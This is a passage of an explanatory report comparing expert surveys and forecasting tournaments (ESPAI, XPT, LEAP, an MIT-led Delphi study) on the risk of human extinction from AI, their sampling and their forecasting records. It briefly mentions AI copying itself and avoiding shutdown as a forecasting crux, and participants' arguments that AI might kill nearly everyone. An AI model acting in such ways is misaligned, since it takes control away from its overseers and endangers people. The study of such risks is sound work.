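Differences in wording among the three questions can hardly explain gaps this wide. The summit's question covered all causes and ended in 2100, and the Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But even on a separate question with identical wording, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

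The Harvard survey also had a high response rate, with 129 of about 180 audience members (72%) answering before the talk. But the audience had already selected itself by choosing to attend. A high response rate does not guarantee a representative sample if the people contacted were unusual to begin with.

ESPAI's respondents do not look like either group, since 42% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. A few people from those groups could still affect the mean. If a tenth of those who answered the general extinction question had the same average estimate as the safety leaders, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 14%.

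The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, falls somewhere in between. It had 169 participants, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. They were also much closer to effective altruism. About 42% of them had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

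Part of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from recruitment. Studying extinction may also draw people towards effective altruism, because those who do it for a living are likely to meet effective altruists, who fund much of that work. Even with effective altruists overrepresented, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, which is not above the median of ESPAI's respondents, though it was for a narrower event.

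XPT also took far more effort than a sixteen-minute questionnaire, and not all participants kept it up for four months. One recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. The arguments participants read may therefore have come mainly from those who cared most.

### The survey that found 3%

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other concerns. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%.

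In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents this as a corrective to media hype but adds that the 3% figure is incomplete. Another 4% of answers were about controlling AI or aligning it with human values. Adding the categories for advanced AI, general safety and disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%.

The 3% is compatible with ESPAI's 5%, so it can't show that ESPAI's respondents were unusually worried. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is almost certain to spread false information widely could easily name false information as the greater worry. ESPAI's respondents ranked their concerns in a similar way. Of eleven harmful scenarios, the spread of false information came top, with 86% saying that it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The results on AI's overall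 outlook are also compatible, since 87% of researchers in the survey that produced the 3% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 68% of ESPAI's respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones.

The 3% figure does show that it is wrong to take ESPAI to mean that AI researchers worry most about extinction. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, makes the general point that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

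### Which researchers should count

Even a survey that everyone answered would describe only the population its organisers had chosen. Mitchell objects that ESPAI leaves out the conferences she regards as the top venues for AI ethics. Including them might well lower the median estimate, because many people in that field consider talk of extinction a distraction, while adding more workshops on AI safety would probably raise it.

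A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that although most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, it would be misleading to cite them as proof that most philosophers do. The comment is mainly about surveys of people who work on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, but the commenter suspects a milder form of the same effect in ESPAI. Perhaps the specialists believe because they know the arguments best, or perhaps they chose the specialism because they already believed. The same two explanations could apply to AI safety researchers' concern about AI. A survey that leaves these researchers out loses the people who have studied the question most, while one that relies on them alone samples people who mostly entered the field because they were already worried.

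The right population to survey depends on what the reader wants to know. ESPAI's population is a good choice for learning whether concern about extinction has spread beyond a small circle, because researchers qualified for it through ordinary technical work and not through an interest in extinction risk. For estimating the size of the risk, there is no obvious reason to prefer people with a recent conference paper, unless writing one is associated with some ability to foresee what AI will do.

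The surveys are weakest on the people whose views a government may care about most, those inside the leading AI companies. Industry researchers were the group most clearly underrepresented among ESPAI's respondents, and a sample drawn from published authors leaves out anyone whose work stays secret. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the team warns that researchers will become harder to reach as companies take over more of the field.

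## What AI researchers know and how well they have forecast

Researchers qualify for ESPAI by publishing at a leading AI venue, which is good evidence that they know how AI systems work. But the chance of an extinction-level outcome also depends on how governments, companies and armies would react to dangerous AI, and on how much damage humanity can recover from. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in these non-technical factors.

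Suppose an AI researcher splits the question into four steps, each assuming the previous ones happen. She estimates an 80% chance that someone will build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, a 25% chance that it would turn against people, a 50% chance that nobody could stop it, and a 50% chance that humanity would never recover. Multiplying these gives 5%. Her work mainly informs the first two estimates. If those are exactly right but each of the other two could reasonably be anything from 20% to 80%, her answer could be anything from 0.8% to 12.8%. A historian of war or an epidemiologist might be able to narrow that range, but would have to guess the first two estimates.

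### When experts forecast well

Knowing a subject and forecasting it are different skills. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists did hardly better on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields, and that simple statistical extrapolation beat both.

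Tetlock's later work showed that some people do forecast well. US intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments on world events, and his team won by finding talented generalists, training them and combining their forecasts. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers) reports that the team's error scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

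In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it can be trusted where the environment is regular and people get prompt feedback on many similar cases. Weather forecasters, for example, learn every day whether they were right about rain. AI researchers get similar feedback when they predict whether an experiment will work, but far less when they predict what AI will be able to do in ten years, and none when they predict whether it will cause human extinction.

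### The forecasts of 2016 and 2022

ESPAI respondents also forecast when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to score. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts after five and a half years using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

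The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. They had expected about nine milestones by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times as fast (0.29), so they were about right on the overall pace. Levermore warns that some of the verdicts on whether milestones had happened were subjective, and that accuracy over a few years may not predict accuracy over decades.

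A score of 0.21 is still only a little better than saying 50% every time. The total was accurate partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which covers the same survey, also concludes that the researchers got the overall pace "just right", but it counts six milestones they expected too early and six they expected too late. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

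The researchers came to think that many of their early dates had been too early. Grace and colleagues compare 18 task forecasts from 2016 with later survey rounds, and 15 of them moved further into the future. The dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later.

The 2022 forecasts erred in the other direction, as AI progressed faster than respondents expected. When the survey closed in August, respondents expected to wait years for an AI that could write a good high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 could do such things within months. Respondents also predicted waits for some tasks that AI had arguably mastered already, which suggests that many did not know the state of the art outside their own specialty.

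### Mathematics, 24 years early

In the 2023 round, researchers put only six of 39 tasks more than ten years away. The table shows when their combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Task | Years from 2023 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
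| Research and write a machine learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

The survey's example of an open problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Researchers expected solving one to take AI longer than any other task on the list, and three years longer than HLMI. These forecasts are consistent, since a machine could outperform human workers at everything and still fail at a problem no human has solved.

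Two Millennium problems were solved within three months of each other in 2026. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model.

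The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day and that several independent programs checked it. The communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than it was the week before.

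The Riemann proof may not meet ESPAI's milestone on a strict reading, because the survey asked for a solution "without more input from humans". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The same report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

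But ESPAI also defines "feasible" generously, counting a task as soon as one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year. AI has solved hundreds of lesser problems from single prompts and two of the most famous ones with varying amounts of help, so the milestone has either arrived or is very close. The forecast for publishable theorems looks almost as bad, although that milestone also requires the AI to choose its own theorems.

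One early arrival does not refute a forecast, because if the chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would still imply about a 7% chance in the first three. But other survey results suggest a deeper misjudgement. Between 2022 and 2023, the launch of ChatGPT led researchers to bring many of their forecast dates forward, but their expected wait for publishable theorems did not change in the one answer format that Grace and colleagues tested. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents chose computing and mathematical occupations more often than any other occupational group. People may overestimate how hard their own kind of work is for a machine.

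It is also too soon to conclude that the 2023 forecasts were generally too cautious. If a robot wires a house in 2027, a forecast of 2040 will look too late, but nobody can show that the forecast was too early until 2040 has passed. For now, most of the errors we can detect are cases where AI moved faster than researchers expected.

### XPT's near-term questions

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited both experts and superforecasters for the XPT, which allows a direct comparison of subject knowledge and forecasting skill. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

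Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups underestimated progress on all four. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
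| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Prediction markets had also given this a low probability, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

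On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four outcomes favour the experts little more strongly than one would alone, because they largely share one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in large language models. If the outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour.

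The experts' lead on AI may not reflect superior knowledge. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from four AI questions.

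Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Knowledge and practice therefore help, but individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

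The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on risks up to 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. These results therefore give little reason to favour either low or high estimates of extinction risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from another survey, in which people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

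A correlation near zero doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run judgement. Thirty-eight questions, many of them easy, measure a person's skill only roughly, which obscures any real relationship. But for now, policymakers can't settle the disagreement about extinction by checking who has been right so far, or by giving more weight to forecasters with better records.

### Why faster progress does not settle the risk

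Researchers underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they may not have underestimated the danger, since most of ESPAI's risk questions have no deadline. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that HLMI will ever exist and a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. Her overall estimate of the risk from HLMI is 4.5%. If she becomes certain that HLMI will arrive within a few years and changes nothing else, her estimate rises only to 5%. The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI exists, so a mistake about whether it will arrive doesn't affect the answer.

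Earlier arrival matters much more if it changes how dangerous HLMI is. Governments and safety researchers would have less time to prepare, which might raise the researcher's estimate from 5% to 10%. But more capable AI could also help people find security flaws, check software and study other AI systems, which might lower the estimate to 3%. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that AI can reason about mathematics better than researchers expected, but it would be weak evidence about which effect is larger.

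Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner but worried somewhat less, so their answers don't follow a simple rule that faster progress means more danger. They may have been wrong to become less worried, but their record of forecasting milestones can't show that. It does show that people who build AI can be badly wrong about it, which is a reason to trust their risk estimates less, whether high or low.

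### How little a rare event can test

Rare events happen too seldom to test forecasts of them easily, and the likelihood ratio shows how little even a hundred of them reveal. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of this outcome is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% if the first forecaster is right

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% if the second is right

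The likelihood ratio therefore favours the lower forecast by only about 2.5 to 1, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now be about 71% confident in the lower forecast. A ratio of 20 to 1 would require about 330 disasters that fail to happen. If just one of the original 100 had happened, the evidence would favour the 1% forecaster by about 4 to 1.

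Brier scores hardly separate the two forecasters either. If no disasters happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, both almost perfect. A logarithmic score heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens, but it can separate these two clearly only after a disaster.

Forecasts of extinction by AI can be tested on only one case. Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help to decide between a forecast of 0.5% and one of 5%, because it would favour the lower forecast by only 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1.

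### Tetlock and Taleb on extreme risks

In 2022, Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that uses "sports-like" contests to assess such events. They would instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a distribution. They are concerned with fat-tailed risks such as wars and pandemics, where one event can do more harm than all the earlier ones combined. A forecaster who is right about a hundred border skirmishes and wrong about one world war would score well despite missing the event that did most of the harm.

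Tetlock and colleagues reply that their programme had a different purpose, which was to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon have a definite outcome. Its organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody has tested how rare events must be before that happens, and it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on the rarest events.

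They also argue that Taleb needs probabilities. If a terrible worst case were enough to justify action, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and separating those from serious ones takes at least a rough judgement of how likely each is.

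Better forecasts also let a cautious government act with fewer false alarms. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, a government that wants to catch 84% of real threats has to accept false alarms in 67% of harmless cases if it relies on ordinary forecasters, but only 50% with superforecasters. The government still has to choose how many false alarms to tolerate. The illustration assumes events of middling probability, so it does not show that superforecasters would have the same advantage in forecasting extinction.

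Tetlock's side has the better argument about the need for probabilities, since a government with a limited budget has to rank threats somehow. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests about whether anyone has shown skill at estimating the rarest threats. It is therefore defensible to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction without believing that their forecasting record shows an estimate of 5% to be accurate.

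Tetlock and colleagues see more promise in forecasting early warning signs, such as small naval clashes that might precede a major war. Such events happen often enough to score forecasts of them, and a president who has seen how well his advisers predicted them may take a warning more seriously. XPT includes shorter-range questions of this kind, and the next group resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. This question will be another test of how well both groups foresee what AI can do, but only an indirect test of how well they judge the harm.

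## Structured panels compared with mailed questionnaires

The typical respondent to the 2023 ESPAI spent 16 minutes on the questionnaire, saw nobody else's answers and could not revise their own. Specialists in expert elicitation instead brief experts on the evidence and let them practise expressing what they know as probabilities. They then ask for the reasons behind each number, show the experts how others answered and let them revise their answers.

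The steps in a structured panel address known weaknesses in expert judgement. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) point out that people with deep knowledge of a subject may be unable to apply it to new circumstances or express it accurately in numbers. Practice can help with the numbers, while reasons and feedback help with misunderstandings. If two researchers differ only over what "severe disempowerment" means, a short discussion would reveal this, but a questionnaire would record it as a disagreement about the danger.

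In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, an engineering and public policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that organisers should use elicitation only where the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. He wants elicitation to build on that research and warns against treating it as a cheap alternative. He also considers words such as "likely" inadequate on their own for expressing uncertainty, and he wants organisers to test and refine their procedure repeatedly.

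In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan defines the practice as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" from experts in their own domain. ESPAI's extinction questions barely fit this definition, because sixteen minutes gives respondents little time for careful reasoning and extinction is only partly within AI researchers' domain. Morgan also distinguishes topics that have real experts from topics where nobody knows enough to make informed predictions. If extinction by AI is the second kind of topic, a better procedure can't make the estimates informative and may only make guesses look more credible.

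Other specialists are more hopeful about structured panels. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of the chance of existential hazards. They found no single best method, but they wanted researchers to use Delphi studies and other structured elicitation more. They also complained that people still often cite estimates from poorly executed work when sounder ones exist.

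### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT-led Delphi study, had three rounds. In September 2025, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about, and could write down their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the group's answers with the anonymous reasons and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

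Written reasons can also expose a bad question. One of the 24 risks concerned harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale of harms didn't cover it. The experts' comments showed that they had interpreted the question in different ways, so the team left the results out of its main charts. A survey that collected only numbers would have produced an average for this risk without revealing those differences.

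Hemming and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), which adds a discussion to the Delphi method.

1. The organisers recruit a varied group of experts.
2. Each expert studies the questions and privately gives a best estimate, with a lower and an upper bound.
3. The organisers show everyone how the estimates compare.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion in which the experts clear up differences over what the questions mean and challenge one another's evidence.
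5. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 quantities that nobody knew at the time, such as turtle strandings and water temperatures on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 participants at random into eight groups and scored their estimates once the monitoring data came in. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and both became more accurate in the second round. This is good evidence that the procedure works for quantities that scientists measure regularly, but nobody can repeat the test for human extinction because there are no monitoring data to score the estimates against.

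SHELF, also called the Sheffield protocol, starts with private judgements too but ends in a consensus. The European Food Safety Authority uses it, for example in *Dietary reference values for sodium*, and recommends no more than six to eight experts. For *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, seven experts met in person and spent the first half day on briefings. They then had to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from the evidence and the discussion. That conclusion did not have to be the average of their own views.

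IDEA doesn't seek consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol, explains that anonymous scores keep peer pressure from distorting individual judgements. IDEA seems the better choice for estimating the risk of extinction from AI, since a single agreed figure would hide how much the experts disagree. Its use is also spreading. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) introduce it to researchers who run trials for rare diseases.

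The upper and lower bounds may matter as much as the discussion. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, where the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. ESPAI has room for only one number, so a researcher who is fairly sure the risk is 5% can look the same as one who thinks it could be anything from 0.1% to 50%.

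The case for structure has limits even in medicine, where researchers have more data. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence to support recommendations on almost any choice of method. It advises organisers to ask about quantities that experts might observe directly, and nobody can observe a probability of extinction. A good procedure also doesn't necessarily make experts more confident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports that working in groups made experts on New Zealand's bays less sure of their judgements, which may be an improvement if they had been too sure before.

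### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply such ideas to extinction is the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because the outcomes come too late to reward accuracy. The XPT therefore also paid participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts and gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Its 169 participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages.

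The reported split of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts is probably reversed, because Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives AI results from 88 superforecasters.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The XPT counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI would therefore count towards ESPAI's 5% but not towards the XPT's 3%.

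The teams argued partly about whether AI could kill nearly everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves. Worried participants replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. Readers cannot judge such arguments from a questionnaire that reports only medians.

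The expert figure comes from only 29 people. With a random sample of that size, a 95% confidence interval for the median AI expert's estimate would run from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. These experts were not randomly sampled, and many experts in the tournament left early. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

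The Unjournal (2024) published two open evaluations of the tournament report. It later asked the AI model Claude to compare the report with the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Claude judged that some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but that the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including more statistical inference. The Unjournal acknowledges that the evaluators or Claude may have been mistaken. Because the tournament had so few experts, though, more attention to statistical uncertainty would have been useful.

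### Why months of argument changed so little

Neither side in the XPT changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and financial incentives to persuade. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon show they were wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

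The pattern in the forecasts is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. An unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics lack feedback too, since an estimate of 0.0001% won't soon be proved wrong either.

Participants offer the simpler explanation that the discussion was poor. One recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. Another doubts that comment threads can change minds on such a complex subject and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspects that strong team identities made people stubborn.

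The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. If those medians are close to the averages, the 22 participants together spent about 1,200 hours, while all 2,778 respondents to ESPAI together spent about 740.

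Neither group's estimates moved much during the panel. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited a development outside the panel, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding and lack of effort can't explain most of the gap between them.

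Different expectations for the next few years don't explain the disagreement either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points.

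Much of the dispute was about timing and what happens after AI overtakes people. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

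The XPT answers follow a similar pattern. The first three rows of the table come from the tournament, and the last two come from a later survey of some participants. AGI here roughly meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour.

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
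| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

The ratios overstate how much the groups converge, because the gap in percentage points is larger in the last row than in the first. The follow-up survey also asked about extinction without naming AI as the cause. Still, a superforecaster who gives 0.38% does not necessarily mean that advanced AI would be safe.

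The remaining disagreement goes beyond AI. Sceptics in the follow-up started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, so part of each person's estimate probably reflects a general outlook on danger rather than knowledge of AI.

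Scholars in other fields also seldom abandon their theories when they work with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had tried adversarial collaboration said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of them had joint experiments to argue about, whereas the debate over extinction has no comparable test.

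### LEAP and the effect of the scenario

LEAP, the institute's newer project, is more like a repeated questionnaire than a tournament. Every month the institute asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters for predictions, and analyses their written reasons.

A panel's main advantage is that it can follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A change in who answered can't explain these increases, though it might explain a shift between ESPAI surveys.

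In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts answered questions about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

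| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts considered the risk by 2100 to be five times as high if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

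These figures are more useful than a single number because a reader can combine them with their own view of progress. Someone who accepts both medians for 2100 and considers the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

This leaves out LEAP's "moderate" scenario, for which the institute's summary gives no risk estimate.

Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the 12% given by the XPT's AI experts, although AI had advanced faster in the meantime than the XPT's participants expected. The two panels had different members, which may well explain more of the difference than anything that happened between 2022 and 2026.

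The size of the disaster matters even more. LEAP asked how likely it is that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who evidently do not dismiss all harm from AI.

### Putting the results side by side

Experts in the MIT-led Delphi study gave 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic measures. But the study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The XPT set its threshold at a tenth of humanity, about 800 million deaths, and its AI experts gave a catastrophe of that size only a 0.35% chance by 2030.

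The Delphi team warns that 10% is only a convenient reference level and that small changes to the scale of harms could move a risk across it. Readers also cannot add up the 18 risks, because one disaster could fall under several of them. Experts rated only their own areas, where they may be especially worried. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The table includes ESPAI's 100-year question for comparison. All results are medians except those of the Delphi study, which are averages.

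| Study | Event | Horizon | Condition | Panel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | None | 655 researchers | 5% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | None | 29 AI experts | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Follow-up to XPT, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | None | 11 concerned experts | 20% |
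| Follow-up to XPT, 2023 | Same | 2100 | None | 11 sceptics | 0.12% |
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | LEAP's experts | 2% |
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | Same | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | LEAP's experts | 10% |
| MIT-led Delphi, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | 272 experts, each rating some risks | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
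| MIT-led Delphi, 2025 | Same | 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | Same | Over 10% for 5 of 24 risks |

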